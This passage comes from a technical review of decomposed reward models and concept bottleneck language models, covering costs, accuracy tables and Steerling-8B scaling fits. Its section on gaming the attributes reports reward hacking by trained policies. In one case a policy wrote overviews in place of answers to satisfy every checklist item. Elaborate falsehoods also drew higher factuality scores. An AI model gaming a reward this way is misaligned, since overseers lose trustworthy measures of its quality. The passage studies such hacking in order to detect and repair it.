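| ArmoRM | 81.2 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork, single score | 79.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

The three rows with the same 72B judge are the best evidence here that decomposition helps. Four fixed attributes beat one overall score on three of the four tests, and a checklist beat both on all four. The comparison is imperfect because the rating scales differ and only the checklist method uses programs. The paper's title is also too strong, since Skywork's reward model led on both tests of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

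Checklists were less accurate than ArmoRM in three of the four categories of the original RewardBench, including safety (71.4 against 90.5). This is another case where training with the more accurate scoring method often produced the worse model.

### Can a policy game the attributes?

A policy that can exploit one overall score can presumably exploit a factuality score too. Go and colleagues give examples of GPT-3.5's factuality ratings, scaled so that the average is 0. An answer that claims "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted the Mona Lisa in the late 18th century, and adds remarks about the painting's name and "poetic" quality, gets 0.28. A one-sentence answer that credits Bernini gets −0.85. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but if elaborate falsehoods usually score higher than plain ones, a policy could learn to elaborate.

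Dividing the reward into attributes helps only if their errors differ. Suppose a reward is the average of K attribute scores, each with an error of variance s², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the reward is then

s²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K

With ten attributes and independent errors, the variance is a tenth of s². If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.91s², a reduction of only 9%. A halo effect produces this kind of correlation.

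Go and colleagues tested how well their models withstand optimisation. They treated an existing reward model as the true standard and trained other models to imitate its preferences. Each imitator then selected the answer it scored highest from up to 256 candidates. The imitator's score for the selected answer rises with the number of candidates, so they measured whether the true score rises too. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.93 on both datasets for Flan-T5's attributes. For an opaque model, it was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP. The correlations for GPT-3.5's attributes were even higher, but that test used at most 16 candidates.

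This is good evidence that attributes reduce reward hacking under mild optimization pressure. But choosing among 256 answers from a small model can expose a flaw only if one of those answers exploits it, whereas reinforcement learning can make such answers steadily more common. The standard used as ground truth was also a reward model, so the test would not reveal a weakness that both models share.

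Go and colleagues argue that a model with only 14 coefficients has little capacity to fit noise in the preference data. As evidence, they report that two attribute models trained on separate halves of the data gave similar rewards, while two opaque models diverged. Their argument addresses noise in people's choices but not flaws in the ratings, because both attribute models used ratings from the same language model and would share its mistakes.

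Gunjal and colleagues applied more optimization pressure by training the policy with reinforcement learning on its own answers. GPT-4o-mini judged answers both in training and on HealthBench. The physicians' criteria were independent of the training rubrics, but a policy that learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's biases could still score higher on both. Such biases are a less plausible explanation for the policy's improvement on a multiple-choice science test.

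In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues saw their policy game the reward by sometimes writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer, presumably because an overview can touch on every item of a checklist. They responded by adding one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight: the answer must address the request directly, without irrelevant material, in a suitable tone.

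The best reply to the objection is that named criteria make gaming easier to diagnose and repair, as this case illustrates. With an opaque reward model, the researchers would have had to collect new preferences and retrain it. Go and colleagues similarly plot how each attribute changes as selection becomes stricter, and find that readability rises less than detail does. Such a plot can show which score is raising the reward, but someone still has to read the answers to tell whether that score reflects gaming or a real improvement.

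Programs make some criteria harder to game, because flattery can't change the result of a word count, but they check very little. When asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, one model produced a few Spanish words followed by gibberish in several languages. The program that checked for Spanish gave it 100, as did the 72B judge when asked for one overall score. Only the judge with the checklist, which covered whether the translation was accurate and complete, gave it 0. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that training with both automatic checks on problems with known answers and rubrics on open questions worked better than training with either alone.

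Better criteria can't correct every mistake by the judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the failures of rubric-based judges on RewardBench 2 and has a separate category for errors that did not come from the rubric. A stronger test of whether attributes prevent gaming would be to train one policy on attribute scores and another on a single score from the same judge, then have people compare the policies' answers without seeing the scores.

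## What a bottleneck costs in accuracy, labelling and compute

A concept bottleneck can add work and make a model less accurate. For example, a judge that scores an answer against a ten-item checklist has more to do than one that gives a single rating. Other bottlenecks may need concept labels before training, calls to a language model for every new text, and extra parameters or training time. Designs reduce some of these requirements by increasing others. A Text Bottleneck Model needs hardly any training but calls GPT-4 for every new text, whereas CB-LLM makes no such calls but needs a score for every concept in every training text.

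### Labelling 560,000 texts

The largest dataset that Sun and colleagues use for CB-LLM is DBpedia, with 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts. Asking a language model about each concept in each text would take about 267 million questions. In their timings, Llama3-8B took 8.75 hours to answer the 476 questions for each of 1,000 texts, while a sentence-embedding model scored every concept in all 560,000 texts in 1.66 hours.

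Those times cover very different amounts of work. Llama3-8B gave about 15 answers a second, so the whole dataset would take it about 4,900 hours, or 204 days. The embedding model measures only similarity, but it was therefore nearly 3,000 times as fast per text, far more than the tenfold saving that Sun and colleagues mention.

The figure of 267 million calls is based on asking one question per call. The table below shows the estimated cost of other ways of asking, assuming 30 tokens of instructions, 70 for the text, 20 for each question and one for each answer. The prices are also assumptions, since real ones vary between models and change often. The cheap model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, and the expensive one costs $5 and $25.

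| Way of asking | Calls | Input tokens | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question per call | 267 million | 32 billion | $3,300 | $167,000 |
| Ten questions per call | 27 million | 8.0 billion | $910 | $47,000 |
| All 476 questions per call | 560,000 | 5.4 billion | $650 | $34,000 |
| All 476 questions, for 10,000 texts only | 10,000 | 0.1 billion | $12 | $600 |

Putting all the questions in one call removes more than 99% of the calls but only 83% of the input tokens, because the model still reads 476 questions for every text. On these assumptions, labelling DBpedia with a cheap model is affordable even with a separate call for each question. Human labels are harder to afford. CEBaB's aspect labels took about 300,000 judgments, with five workers labelling four aspects of each of 15,089 texts.

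The option in the last row saves the most. Distillation uses the same idea: a small network learns to imitate a large model's labels on a sample, then labels the rest. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a sample can be enough for prediction. Their baseline with Llama3-8B labels for only 1,000 DBpedia texts was 98.4% accurate, against 99.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Distillation is unavoidable at the scale of pretraining. Guide Labs had 11.1 billion chunks of text and 33,732 concepts. At 15 answers a second, checking every chunk for every concept would take nearly 800,000 years. Guide Labs instead trained a classifier on 2.3 million tagged chunks, about one in every 4,800, but the classifier's labels got lower ratings than the original tags.

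Another way to save money is to use only a small language model for the labels, as Bhan and colleagues do for CT-CBM in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

### Calls and training time

Training data needs labelling only once, but a Text Bottleneck Model must also annotate each new text it processes. Suppose a website receives a million reviews a day and asks 30 questions about each. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured when asking one question at a time, the website would need to run 23 copies of their Llama3-8B setup around the clock. A decision tree would need fewer annotation calls, and CB-LLM needs none.

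Sun and colleagues describe CB-LLM's training time as about equal to that of ordinary fine-tuning, which is true of their two largest datasets. On DBpedia, training took 9.18 hours, against 9.20 for the ordinary classifier, and scoring the concepts added 18% to the total. On AG News, scoring and training together took 2.27 hours, 68% more than the 1.35 hours for fine-tuning. The extra hour hardly matters for a classifier of this size, but the same percentage increase would matter for a large model.

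### Accuracy across methods

The table compares bottlenecks with ordinary models on the same data. All scores are percentages or have been multiplied by 100.

| Bottleneck | Task | Baseline | Baseline score | Bottleneck score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | DBpedia, 14 topics | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 99.2 | 99.3 | +0.1 |
| CB-LLM | AG News, 4 topics | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 95.1 | 94.5 | −0.6 |
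| CB-LLM without label correction | SST2, film sentiment | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 90.1 | −4.5 |
| C³M | CEBaB, star ratings | RoBERTa, same enlarged data | 73.1 | 72.9 | −0.2 |
| Concept Layers | Yelp, sentiment | Original network | 90.8 | 90.8 | 0.0 |
| Gated adapters, joint training | AG News, 4 topics | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.8 | 94.4 | −0.4 |
| Gated adapters, joint training | Toxic comments (F1) | Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 71.6 | 70.8 | −0.8 |
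| Gated adapters, joint training | GoEmotions, 28 emotions (F1) | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 52.3 | 45.9 | −6.4 |
| Text Bottleneck Model | Three sentiment tasks | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 90.0 | 89.6 | −0.4 |
| Text Bottleneck Model | Patent subjects | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 60.4 | 46.4 | −14.0 |
| Text Bottleneck Model | Fake news | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 95.0 | 75.5 | −19.5 |
| CHiLL, answer probabilities | Death in hospital (AUROC) | Fine-tuned Clinical BERT | 87.4 | 80.6 | −6.8 |

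Differences within a method are more informative than differences between methods, because the baselines vary in strength. Ludan and colleagues' strongest baseline was fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Some of the large gaps in the table would shrink or disappear if they were measured against their weaker baselines.

A weak baseline can make a bottleneck look like an improvement. With Gemma2-2B, Sun and colleagues' CB-LLM reached 98.6% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 96.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. But fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller network, had scored 97.8% on the same task, so the Gemma baseline was probably poorly tuned. With GPT-2, CB-LLM was 1.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on AG News, a larger gap than the 1% that Sun and colleagues give in their conclusion.

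The narrow layer seems to cause most of the drop in F1 on GoEmotions, rather than the extra training terms that Ranjbar and colleagues use to keep concepts few and distinct. A control with the same multi-layer design but without those terms scored 45.1, slightly below the full model's 45.9. F1 fell most on rare emotions, and the 6.4-point gap comes from a version of F1 that weights every emotion equally. The gap is 3.3 points when F1 weights every individual decision equally.

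### Why easy tasks say little about hard ones

Most of the small losses in the table are on sentiment and topic tasks, where a few clues usually determine the answer. An article that mentions a striker, a penalty and a final is about sport. Each clue supports that conclusion independently, so a weighted sum of concept scores works well. Ordinary models also score above 94% on most of these datasets, which makes it hard to distinguish better methods from worse ones.

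Inference between sentences is different because the answer depends on how two texts relate. Suppose the task is to determine whether two sentences agree, one concept records whether the first says the restaurant is full, and another records whether the second does. If all four combinations of scores are equally common, a linear readout can get at most three of them right. Adding the concept "the two sentences agree" would solve the problem, but the annotator would then have to label the answer to the task itself.

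Multi-step reasoning poses a similar difficulty. To work out whether a group of five can afford dinner, a model has to find the prices, add them up and compare the total with a budget. A fixed list of concepts would need a place for each intermediate result, and these results vary from problem to problem. Written explanations can include them, but early explanation pipelines lost far more accuracy on commonsense questions than on sentence inference.

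Long documents mainly make annotation harder. The annotator has to read a complete hospital record for each set of questions, and a fact on one page may qualify an answer from another. The CHiLL result in the table is one of the few on long documents, but it is weak evidence about the effect of length because CHiLL's questions also covered only a small part of what a patient's notes contain.

Ranjbar and colleagues ran a more controlled test of a difficult output. They removed one verb from a sentence and had a Qwen language model fill the gap from its full vocabulary. They compared a version that predicted through 768 concept scores with one that had the same fine-tuning but no concept layer.

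| Test | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct, all gaps | 52.7% | 50.8% |
| Correct word in the top ten, all gaps | 86.8% | 80.9% |
| First choice correct, auxiliary verbs | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| First choice correct, other verbs | 43.4% | 38.8% |

The concept layer didn't reduce accuracy when the missing word was an auxiliary such as "was" or "have". There are few auxiliaries, and grammar often determines which one fits. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points for other verbs, where the model had to choose among far more possibilities. This suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on how much detail the output requires. Ranjbar and colleagues point out that filling in one missing word doesn't show how the design would perform in dialogue, instruction following or long-form writing.

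### Matched models with and without the concept layer

The best way to measure the effect of a concept layer is to train the same model with and without it. Guide Labs did this for next-token models and for diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which gave four model families. For each family, it chose four compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes at each budget, using fewer tokens for larger models to stay within the budget.

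For each budget C, a curve through the results gives the best number of parameters, P*, and the lowest loss, L*. Guide Labs then fits two power laws,

P* ∝ C^α_P,  L* ∝ C^α_L

to the four values from each family. A separate fit to all the runs has the form

L = L∞ + A/P^α + B/D^β

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The fourth column of the table is calculated from α_L.

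| Family | α_P | α_L | Fall in loss when compute rises tenfold | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.528 | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.857 |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.621 | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 0.632 | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.503 | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.942 |

Guide Labs concludes that the concept layer shifts the exponents by "a small, fixed per-backbone offset", and that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. But a different exponent means the gap in loss changes with scale. Suppose a next-token model with concepts has a loss 5% higher than the same model without them at some level of compute. With these exponents, the two losses would be equal once compute had grown slightly more than 100-fold, and beyond that the model with concepts would have the lower loss.

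That is hard to believe as a prediction about large models. The values of L∞ are also much lower for the models with concepts, but restricting a model shouldn't lower L∞, which should mainly reflect how unpredictable the text is. Guide Labs gives a plausible reason for the steep curves. The concept list is the same size in every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of all parameters at the 10M size, and the smallest models waste much of their capacity on it. As models grow, this waste shrinks, so the loss falls faster than it otherwise would. The exponents therefore reflect the shrinking overhead and can't establish how the concept layer affects loss in the long run.

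The concept layer's relative overhead shrinks as models grow, if the list of concepts stays the same length. Guide Labs reports that the layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and expects this share to fall below 1% in frontier models. If Steerling-8B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, which fits the other sizes that Guide Labs reports, then scoring the 33,732 named concepts and storing their vectors takes 2 × 4,096 × 33,732 ≈ 276 million parameters, which would be most of the 4%.

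In an earlier post, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs called the cost a "fixed tax". They compared models at three sizes, using the design without a residual. On a logarithmic plot of loss against compute, the lines with and without concepts were nearly parallel, so concepts raised the loss by a roughly constant percentage. The later study found clearly different slopes for both kinds of model, so the two results are incompatible, although both support the same reassuring conclusion.

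The matched runs also used far less compute than Steerling-8B. The largest run without the concept layer used 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs), and the largest with it used 3.09 × 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², which is 760 times as much as the largest run without the layer. Guide Labs reports no comparable 8B model without the layer. Training one would presumably take about as long as pretraining Steerling-8B, which took 21 days on 320 A100 graphics cards.

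Guide Labs instead tests whether the small models with concepts predict Steerling-8B's loss. The fit with L∞ predicts 2.61, a simple power law predicts about 2.25, and the actual loss was 2.72. The first fit's error of 0.11 means that Steerling-8B gave the typical hidden token about 10% less probability than predicted. That is a respectable extrapolation over a factor of nearly 250 in compute, and it suggests that the loss of a model with concepts is fairly predictable, but the test doesn't measure how much lower the loss would have been without them.

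The same study reports that the four interpretability metrics improve with compute. The fits are noisy, explaining 50% to 73% of the variation among the small models. Steerling-8B's concept contribution was 0.876, below the predicted 0.919, while its independence loss was 1.55, much better than the predicted 2.19. Guide Labs attributes the better independence loss to continued disentangling at scale. However, about half of the apparent improvement came from mid-training with a revised independence loss, and the small models had no mid-training.

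### "Within about 10%" of other models

Guide Labs also compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The comparison uses seven benchmarks covering commonsense, science, general knowledge and mathematics. The last column leaves out the two mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Average of seven tests | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
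| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

The claim that Steerling-8B comes "within ∼10%" of these models is roughly right for their combined average of 57.8, but Llama 2 and DeepSeek lower that average. Steerling-8B scores 14% below Llama 3 8B and 23% below OLMo 2 7B.

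Steerling-8B has a higher average than Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of its mathematics scores. Without the two mathematics tests, its average is the lowest of all seven models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was 14.0 after pretraining, close to Llama 2's 13.1. It rose to 44.4 after mid-training, for which Guide Labs had added mathematical text. The advantage over the older models therefore reflects the training data and is very weak evidence about the effect of the concept layer.

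The comparison also can't show how much of Steerling-8B's shortfall is due to the concept layer. Steerling-8B was trained with less compute, different data and a diffusion objective, and Guide Labs took the other models' scores from those models' own reports, which may have used different test procedures. LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model, but its data and compute differ too. Some of the shortfall probably has nothing to do with concepts. During pretraining, Steerling-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak, which Guide Labs attributes to hiding too much of the input. Mid-training later raised the score from 29.8 to 46.4.

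The comparison does establish that an 8B model with a concept layer can be a usable language model. The extra losses did not prevent Steerling-8B from training properly, although one might have expected them to at this size.

### Obstacles to larger models

The parameter overhead is small only if the concept list is short. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and a million named concepts in a model as wide as Steerling-8B would take about 8.2 billion parameters, doubling its size. They could take up a smaller share of a wider model, because the other layers grow much faster with width than the concept layer does. In a trillion-parameter model with hidden states of 16,384 numbers, a million concepts would take 33 billion parameters, or about 3% of the total.

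Labels are likely to be a harder limit. A longer list of concepts includes more rare ones, and a classifier has fewer examples of each to learn from. Guide Labs says its system scales to over a hundred thousand concepts, but three quarters of those are unnamed units, which don't need labels.

Adding unnamed capacity doesn't seem to help much. When Guide Labs increased the number of unnamed units from three times the number of named concepts to five times, no metric improved measurably. This suggests that the smaller model used in that test already had enough unnamed units. The test doesn't show how to move what those units contain into named concepts, which would make more of the output readable.

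Guide Labs's training stops at supervised fine-tuning, while many current instruction-tuned and reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. An ordinary reward depends on the answer and not on which part of the concept layer produced it, so this training could make the model rely more on unnamed units or use named ones in new ways. Guide Labs proposes rewards that also depend on the concepts but has not tested them.

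The explanations would also become very long. Steerling-8B uses up to 160 named concepts and unnamed units per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning could have 1.6 million contributions. Adding these up over each chunk would shorten the list, but most named concepts describe topics, so they might show that a passage concerns probability but not that the model had just divided by the wrong total.

Steerling-8B is far from frontier models in both ability and compute. After mid-training, it scored 8.0% on the harder of the two mathematics tests and 8.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. If a frontier training run uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOPs, extrapolating to that scale would cover a factor of about 1,300 in compute, compared with the factor of 250 that led to the error of 0.11.

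Some problems that appeared at 8B did not show up in smaller trials. The masking schedule that lowered MMLU scores had looked slightly better in a trial with a one-billion-parameter model, and the late rise in the independence loss had not appeared in such trials. Validation loss stayed roughly level while MMLU fell, so a good forecast of the loss at frontier scale would not be enough to show that the model's abilities or its concepts would remain intact.
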